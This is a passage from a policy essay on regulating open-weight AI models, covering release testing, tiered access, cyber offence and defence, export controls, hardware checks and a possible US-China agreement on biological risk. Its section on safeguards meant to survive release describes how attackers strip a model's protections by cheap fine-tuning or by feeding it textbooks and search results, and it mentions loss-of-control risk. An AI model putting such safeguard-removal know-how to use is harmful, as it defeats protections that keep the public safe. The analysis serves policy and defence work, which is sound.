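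Kaplow and Shavell argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's argument for limits holds only if the government must charge a fixed rate, and that a tax that can rise with the harm is better than a limit. For a catastrophic capability, however, officials would have no reliable estimate of the harm to base the tax on, and few developers could pay it. Weitzman's result also assumes that planners can assign probabilities to costs and damages. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, notes that many people consider the uncertainty about the climate too severe to assign probabilities, and catastrophic misuse of AI is probably no easier to predict. Weitzman's argument therefore favours a limit for these models but is little help in deciding where to set it.

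### The value of waiting

Suppose users would gain $2 billion a year from an open-weight model for three years, until a better one replaces it. There is a 2% chance that the model has a catastrophic capability, in which case publishing it would lead to $200 billion of expected damage. A six-month test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

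Publishing immediately brings $6 billion of benefits and $4 billion of expected damage. Testing first forfeits half a year of benefits and keeps some harmless models from ever being released, but it reduces the expected damage to $0.8 billion.

| Decision | Net benefit if 2% of such models are dangerous | Net benefit if 0.2% are |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $2.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Test for six months, then publish if it passes | $3.9 billion | $4.7 billion |
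| Never publish | $0 | $0 |

With these figures, testing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.8%. At 2%, testing is better than publishing immediately as long as it takes less than about a year and a half. A government therefore needs a way to decide which models are suspicious enough to test, since testing all of them would waste more than it saved.

Waiting is valuable mostly because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is published. If the same model were closed and its developer could withdraw it after 5% of the damage had happened, immediate release would be worth about $5.7 billion and testing first about $4.6 billion. In that case, the developer should release it immediately and monitor it for harm. This works only if the early harm is small enough to serve as a warning. Withdrawing the model does little good if its first misuse starts a pandemic.

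*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models technologies whose risks society can learn about over time, and finds that gradual adoption is best. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. For open-weight models, gradual adoption means giving access in stages before publishing the weights.

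The example also assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent model during the six months. If someone does, the delay prevents less harm at the same cost.

### Four positions on open release

The companies that signed the industry letter published by Microsoft want no special rule for open models. They would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. They point out that attackers can break into closed models, and that if a few closed models do all the advanced work, each becomes a single point of failure. These are good reasons to regulate closed models too. But a rule that waits for demonstrated harm suits closed models much better, because their developers can still act when the harm appears.

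Dario Amodei set out a second position in a statement that Anthropic published a few days after the letter. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking risks, biological risks, and alignment risks such as loss of control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese models, arguing that it would not affect the people most likely to cause harm. He worries more that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. To prevent this, he recommends keeping advanced chips from China and stopping large-scale distillation.

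The main text doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer could release it anyway, the rule would only inform people of the danger, so the proposal makes most sense with a power to block release. Open models would probably fail more often than closed ones, because testers would have to ignore any safeguards that users can remove. Anthropic would benefit from this because its leading models are closed. That is a reason for somebody else to write the tests, but dangerous models should still fail them.

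Tiered release replaces the single decision with several levels of access. Özcan and colleagues would make a model more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. Most models would stay freely available, including those already published. Above a danger threshold, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as approved scientists access UK Biobank health data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

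*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises the present system, in which each developer judges its own release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other available models, which the article calls a "moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

The download tier is the plan's weak point because one leaked copy of the weights defeats the whole restriction, unlike a leaked health record, which harms one patient. If 200 laboratories hold the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. The sandbox is therefore the safer tier for the most dangerous models.

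The strictest position is that nobody should publish the weights of frontier models, meaning those at least as capable as the best closed models. The main reason is that a frontier model may have abilities nobody has seen before. A model six months behind is more familiar, because developers have already watched people use closed models of similar ability. Some companies have followed this practice voluntarily. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and in 2025 Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed.

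Brooks replies in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that such caution has serious drawbacks. If only closed models are good enough for important work, businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies and lose the privacy and control that open weights offer. Brooks adds that a model's safeguards are only one protection among many. For instance, banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. Governments should therefore allow open release by default and restrict it only on strong evidence of a risk that they can't reduce in ways with fewer drawbacks.

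This reply is partly out of date. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which has been hard to defend for hacking since AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a rule based on the frontier is also flawed, because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals rather than on how dangerous it is. It would block a harmless model that happened to be the best in the world, and a year later it would allow a dangerous one because closed models had moved further ahead.

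Brooks and Amodei disagree less than they appear to. Brooks would accept outside testing before release, as long as the developer makes the final decision. They would disagree most about a model whose test results were unclear. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, left it unclear whether AI helped novices. Brooks's rule would let the developer publish such a model because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, while tiered release would make the developer wait until someone had shown that it was safe. The example of waiting supports tiered release for a model with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, and Brooks's rule for nearly all others.

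### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The industry letter's signatories expect wide access to help defenders, partly because many teams will find more flaws than a few teams would. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. Which side benefits more may well differ between hacking and biology.

The best evidence on hacking comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so they could secure their own products and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which couldn't get the model. The Glasswing group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed, relative to the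 comparison group, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, but Mosk found no sign that they took advantage. The share of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Much of this fall occurred because the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled while the number exploited stayed about the same. More encouragingly, a disclosed flaw was about 70% less likely to be one that attackers were already using, which fits the idea that defenders were finding flaws first.

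Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, also changed what they worked on. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, so some of the benefit spread to other companies.

These results are good evidence that giving defenders a strong model helps them, but not that publishing its weights would help them, because attackers didn't get Mythos. Anthropic also chose the participants, which are among the world's largest software companies and can fix flaws faster than most. The data also don't show whether customers installed the fixes.

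Installing fixes may become the main difficulty, because a model that finds thousands more software flaws doesn't add staff to fix them. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes a directive that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in June 2026. The directive replaced fixed deadlines for federal civilian agencies with a system that puts the most dangerous flaws first and lets low-risk ones wait. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but some known flaws in government systems no longer have a deadline for being fixed.

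AI can favour attackers even when it improves attack and defence equally. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders must discover flaws and then patch them, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the slower of these two steps outpaces the growth of attacks. At first, attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, so the expected number of exploits is 34. After AI doubles both sides' underlying abilities, attacks grow at 0.55 and patching rises to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50, so the expected number of exploits has no limit. Defenders could keep their lead with other starting rates, so the model shows only that equal access can change the balance.

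Publication also helps some groups more than others. In Commey's illustrative figures, opportunists gain the most from it after a year, and scattered defenders gain slightly more than sophisticated attackers, who find substitutes faster. Wide access to hacking models could therefore narrow the gap between a volunteer programmer and a foreign intelligence service while greatly increasing the number of amateur criminals.

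Defenders have a much harder task in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the first vaccines still took about eleven months to get through trials and authorisation, and much longer to reach most of the world. A model that helped both sides with design would save an attacker perhaps years of learning, but the vaccine-maker only a few days. Amodei makes this argument using Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated those vaccines, and says defence would take years even in the best case.

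The asymmetry is a reasoned prediction that nobody has measured. Two American reports from 2025, which Özcan and colleagues compare, also differed on how soon models might create the danger. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that specialised biological design tools couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Both organisations agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise.

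Some biological defences are quick, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a few hundred companies and laboratories could run these with controlled access to a model, without everyone having the weights. By contrast, every hospital and volunteer software project needs help defending against hacking. The case for a firm limit is therefore stronger in biology, where the damage from a single release could rise as steeply as in Weitzman's river example, and the release would add little to the public's defences.

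### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer might avoid the choice between publishing and withholding by making a model that stays safe after publication. The most direct method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or habits such as toxic language. Some filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for thousands of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. But someone who already had suitable training text might be able to run that many steps in minutes, for tens of dollars.

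In tests from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Casper and colleagues discuss, a filtered model with no training in biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker could connect such a model to a search engine. The model might search badly, as people do in subjects they don't know, but Casper and colleagues know of no study that has tested this in large models.

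Another method trains the finished model to resist change. Researchers often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack these models, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Methods that protect the model for longer tend to damage its general knowledge.

Amodei mentions modular training as a promising newer approach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method that adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of the model's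 knowledge of virology. A developer could publish the model without the module and let approved laboratories use the complete version.

Roland and colleagues compared this method with training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. With five combinations, their method needed a fifth of the computation. It also removed knowledge far better than filtering when some of the sensitive text had no label, as would often happen in practice. They tested it on virology, hacking, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model in the removed subjects.

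In their simplest experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and then removed some of the topics. Afterward, the model was as good on one removed topic as an ordinary model is 61% of the way through training. Filtering that topic out of the training data instead left 65%, so most of what remained probably came from the general English that all the stories share. Virologists' knowledge may be easier to separate from general knowledge than a story topic like missing a deadline, but a dangerous protocol also draws on ordinary biology.

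The attacks in these tests were mild, using only about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, which can also happen with filtered models. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as their largest model, and nobody has published a test of the method at that scale.

None of these methods would justify publishing a dangerous model without testing it. But they fit well with a testing rule, because a model that would otherwise fail the test could pass if its developer used them successfully. Testers would have to use textbooks and search tools in their attacks. Modules and filtering are both more promising for biology than for hacking, because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap more in hacking.

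### Delaying release until defences are ready

A middle course is to give a model to defenders first and publish the weights later. Glasswing resembled the first half of this plan, though Anthropic had no intention of making Mythos Preview generally available. The delay helps only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers get something equivalent and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

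*P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, *λ* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the delay in years. With Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for *λ*, which means that attackers take just over a year on average, the results are:

| Defenders' average time to deploy | 6-month delay | 1-year delay | No public release |
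|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% | 34% |

Defenders who install fixes quickly get most of the benefit of a delay in its first six months. Attackers are likely to reach slow defenders before they install fixes even if the developer never publishes the model, because attackers find another route. Money for installing fixes may therefore protect slow defenders better than a longer delay. In Commey's baseline case, a delay of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards, but Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

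A fixed date is simple to enforce, but it may come before defenders are ready. Commey would instead tie release to milestones, such as tested fixes, coverage of important open-source software, and help for organisations that can't protect themselves. Someone independent of the developer would have to judge whether defenders had met the milestones, since a developer that wants customers will tend to declare them met early, and one that wants to protect its paid service may never do so. The milestones would also have to be modest, because some flaws will always remain and a rule that required defenders to fix them all would ban publication permanently. A better milestone might be that the operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems have fixed the most dangerous flaws the model can find.

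Who gets early access matters as much as the length of the delay. Mosk notes that Glasswing left some countries more secure than others, and at first it excluded independent researchers and most smaller companies. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who need to fix them. This could help defenders who never get the model, but the announcement did not include the number of flaws fixed.

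Delaying release is much less suitable for biological risks. Better vaccines, protective equipment and DNA screening would take years to put in place, by which time the model would be obsolete and its developer would have little reason to publish it. Requiring developers to wait for these defences would in practice amount to a ban on publishing models that could help someone start a pandemic.

For hacking, a delay of several months looks workable when the developer controls the timing, but in 2026 Moonshot controlled it instead. Glasswing's first members had about seven months from the April launch before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. No American rule could have made Moonshot wait for the defenders.

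## Making rules work when models are released abroad

A country can stop its own developers from publishing weights, but its citizens can still download whatever developers in other countries publish. Suppose ten developers can train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year. (These figures are invented.) The chance that at least one publishes is 89%. If four of the ten are American and the US government forbids them to publish, the chance falls only to 74%. To reduce it to 26%, the government would also have to cut the chance for each of the other six from 20% to 5%.

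An American rule achieves more if American developers are well ahead. If the other six need another six months to train such a model, the rule gives defenders at least that much time. After that, the result depends on developers the government doesn't control. The government can try to make their models weaker, govern the hardware that runs them, offer users a better model, or persuade other governments to impose restrictions too.

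### Keeping chips from foreign developers

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. If Chinese developers have less computing power, they should train weaker models, or train equally capable ones later, and the weights they publish should be less dangerous.

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind as a result. But the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail closed ones by months. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) attributes this partly to openness, because wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Much of that work is done on chips the Chinese developers don't own.

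It is also hard to tell how much of the shortage the controls cause. The United States loosened them in late 2025, but Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. China's government apparently prefers to build up its own chipmakers, even if this means shortages for a while. Smuggling also continues.

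Kyle Chan suggested that the shortage may also give developers more reason to publish their weights. Cheung and Wang add that once a model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it directly. Those chipmakers are still far behind Nvidia. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that chip restrictions will give American companies a few years of lead time but won't stop China from eventually making advanced chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", which developers handle partly by spending more of their engineers' time.

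The controls are weakest for open weights because they have to work before training. A Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre, a practice the Commerce Department addressed in an interim rule in November 2026. The company needs the chips for only one successful training run before it can publish the weights.

### Preventing distillation

A developer with few chips can also save effort by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. If American companies could prevent this, foreign developers would have to create their own training data, and their open models might fall further behind.

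DeepSeek's small model, trained on about 800,000 examples from the company's own R1, shows how effective the method can be. If another developer bought as many examples from a closed American model, at 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that would be $40 per account, about as much as an ordinary customer spends. The American company could look for accounts with similar questions or shared payment details, but strict checks would also block some honest customers.

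Preventing distillation might not make much difference to the strongest models. Nobody outside Moonshot AI knows whether or how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Any company with enough chips can also run an open model such as K3.1 Pro on its own machines and train on the outputs without anyone noticing. Measures against distillation are therefore most useful for protecting abilities that no open model has yet.

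### Building checks into the hardware

Gomes, who prefers checks built into chips to limits on weights, draws mainly on the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The results from many chips could be combined to prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the model or its data. Several governments could jointly control the rules.

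He suggests starting with three rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved copies, which nobody can duplicate.
3. Chips report regularly to an oversight body, and those that miss a report lose some of their abilities.

Neither of the first two rules fits open-weight models well. Removing K3's safeguards would take too little computation to appear in the record of large training runs. The rule against duplication would cover more cases, but a model that nobody can copy without approval is no longer open in the usual sense. The chips would also have to recognise K3 after someone had changed its weights.

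Chips already in use would have few or none of these checks. Gomes compares these chips to the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, which governments phased out over many years by setting stricter standards for new products. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and all new chips had the checks, chips without them would provide half of that capacity after one year and an eighth after three.

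That would be good progress in governing the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of the newest chips, but it wouldn't help much with models that are already public. Every replaced refrigerator helps the ozone layer because the damage depends on total emissions, but an attacker who wants to run K3 needs only one old server.

Some new chips, such as those in military systems, would have to work offline. For these, Gomes proposes licences that the chip can verify by itself and that must be renewed periodically. A chip would slow down or stop when its licence expired.

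Manufacturers would also need a reason to cooperate. Gomes would let them sell to more countries if their chips contained the checks. He cites an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. But Lohn thinks China's leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that someone could cut off in a crisis. A chip that an outside body can slow down would worsen that fear. China could use Huawei's chips instead, unless it helped write the rules.

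### Paying for a domestic alternative

A government can also try to draw users away from foreign models by funding a better domestic one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) urges the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority and warns that it will otherwise cede the global market to China. An article in Just Security (2026) argues that American firms' adoption of Chinese models is displacing American open-source developers.

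Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight development the greatest single threat to the country's leadership in AI. On this view, a subsidy would be wasted if a release restriction stopped developers from publishing the models it funded.

A subsidy could work well for ordinary users. A hospital that worries about insecure code or hidden political bias would probably choose an American model if it were as good and as cheap to run as a Chinese one. But the government would have to keep paying, because a better Chinese model might appear within months.

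A subsidy does much less to prevent misuse. Criminals can remove an American model's safeguards too, or keep using the Chinese one. If the subsidised model were better at hacking than any existing open model, the government would have paid to increase the risk. The government should therefore put the model through the same tests as any other before publication.

### Countries that cannot train their own models

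Most governments have little influence over American or Chinese developers and depend on what those developers publish. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the graphics chips that AI needs.

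CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that countries increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier. Like any other user, a government can use the model privately and keep it permanently, and it can also adapt the model to its own language. After the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

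CNAS replies that sovereignty should mean having a service that keeps working in a crisis, and that American companies can usually provide this better than local ones. That may be true of power cuts and cyberattacks, but it is less convincing when the crisis is a dispute with Washington.

Open weights reduce countries' dependence on foreign AI developers but don't end it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in the newsletter consensusdrift, counted 40 national or regional language-model projects that disclose how they built their models. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open model, and four did both. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the models they built on, and Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36. Governments that build on open models therefore depend on Meta's release policy as well as on China's.

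The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another. A second article in Lawfare compares the free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone markets. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A model is easier to leave than a telephone network, because a government that already has the weights can keep running them without its supplier, though it could lose access to the next model.

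In October 2026, China proposed export controls on some AI technology. The proposal prompted CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* and made that loss seem more likely. Countries without their own models therefore have reason to oppose a US-Chinese agreement that would stop publication and give them nothing in return. Gomes would offer them international funding for approved chips in public services and let regional bodies such as the African Union check compliance.

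### What China has decided so far

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". His next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech with a warning about loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks officials give openness and control equal weight and haven't decided how to balance them. He therefore disagrees with the many observers who concluded that China would keep supporting open weights whatever the risk.

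The Chinese government could stop any company in China from publishing weights, so it evidently considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict releases, since it already checks identities online and watches what people post. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen is more likely to do so. Officials may also feel they have time, because Chinese models are usually behind American ones and any unexpected danger should appear in the United States first.

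Webster asked in August whether officials would tolerate the release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In November Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Officials either accepted the risk or didn't know how capable the model was.

Chinese scholars have proposed more selective rules. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier plan from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic models would only file paperwork, developers of frontier models would face security reviews and export controls, and the most sensitive models would generally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. These were still proposals in August.

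The Chinese government has since moved towards control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that it had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring publication. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

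AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not providing access through an API or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Chinese developers could therefore keep selling access to a model whose weights the government wouldn't let them publish.

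Two weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would probably not stay free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a sign that the government can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The draft supports either view, because the government could grant the simplified licence routinely or use it to block releases.

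### Whether developers will stop publishing for commercial reasons

Chinese companies may close their best models without any government order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks it did so for commercial reasons, since it has a large cloud business and can serve customers itself. Alibaba returned to publishing its best weights with Qwen 3.8, but followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

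Suppose hosts sell $100 million of access to an open model each year and pay the developer 10%, or $10 million. If the developer closed the model, kept a quarter of that business and made a 50% margin, it would earn $12.5 million. Closing the model would therefore be more profitable, but only if the developer had enough chips to serve those customers. Looser American chip controls could thus lead to stronger Chinese models, with fewer of them open.

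American customers' distrust of Chinese APIs gives Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing weights. A manager at Z.ai said these customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, but will run the company's weights on machines they control.

Fees and closure affect safety very differently. Fees give governments a contract to regulate but leave the model's files public. Closure lets the developer watch for misuse, but the developer may not watch carefully, and foreign governments can't easily check whether it does.

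### What an agreement on biological risk would have to verify

The United States and China have more reason to agree on biological risks than on most other AI risks, because a pandemic could easily reach both countries and neither needs public models that help people cause one. They already agree that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. They are not known to have negotiated a limit on open weights. A narrow limit might commit both governments to blocking publication of any model that could substantially help someone make a pandemic pathogen.

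| What each government would promise | What the other could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To have every covered model tested before publication | Advance notice and test results | Small biological models may escape notice |
| To test what attackers could make of it | Joint tests without safeguards | The test materials are dangerous too |
| To allow publication only of the version that passed | A digital fingerprint of the files | Others may add dangerous knowledge later |
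| To keep failed models secure | Inspections of the developer's security | Inspectors could learn how to steal the weights |

The fingerprint is the easiest part. It is a short code calculated from the model's files, and changing even one weight changes the code. Testers could record it before release, and anyone could recalculate it from the published files.

Breaches would also be easier to detect than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined the convention in 1975 but secretly ran a large weapons programme. Because a developer can't hide a model it releases to the public, the other government could download the weights and test them within weeks. By then it would be too late to withdraw them, so most of the checking would have to happen before publication.

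The two governments could each test their own developers' models and exchange the results. This would protect company secrets, but one careless or dishonest test could let a dangerous model through. Both governments could instead test every model. If each test caught 80% of the dangerous models and the tests' errors were independent, 4% would pass both. Testing twice would also block more harmless models. If each test wrongly failed 5% of them, almost 10% would fail at least one.

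Joint testing would give each government a chance to delay its rival's products, so the agreement would need fixed deadlines and a way to settle disputes. Developers would also have to let foreign testers use unpublished weights. Neither side would do this readily after the American accusations of distillation and China's discussions about punishing leaks of AI technology. The testers could work on the developer's own machines, with sealed hardware to confirm that they were testing the right files, which is a much smaller job than monitoring all the world's chips.

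Both governments would need to use the same pass mark. The Wire China warns that without reliable measurements, an open model that meets a badly set pass mark will spread everywhere. The two governments might also interpret the same results differently if the results were as unclear as those of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. They could agree to block models with unclear results, but this would also block some harmless ones.

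The agreement wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Few of them could train a leading general-purpose model without American or Chinese chips or cloud services, so the two governments could require them to follow the same rules as a condition of access. The governments would have much less influence over a university that trained a small model on genetic sequences.
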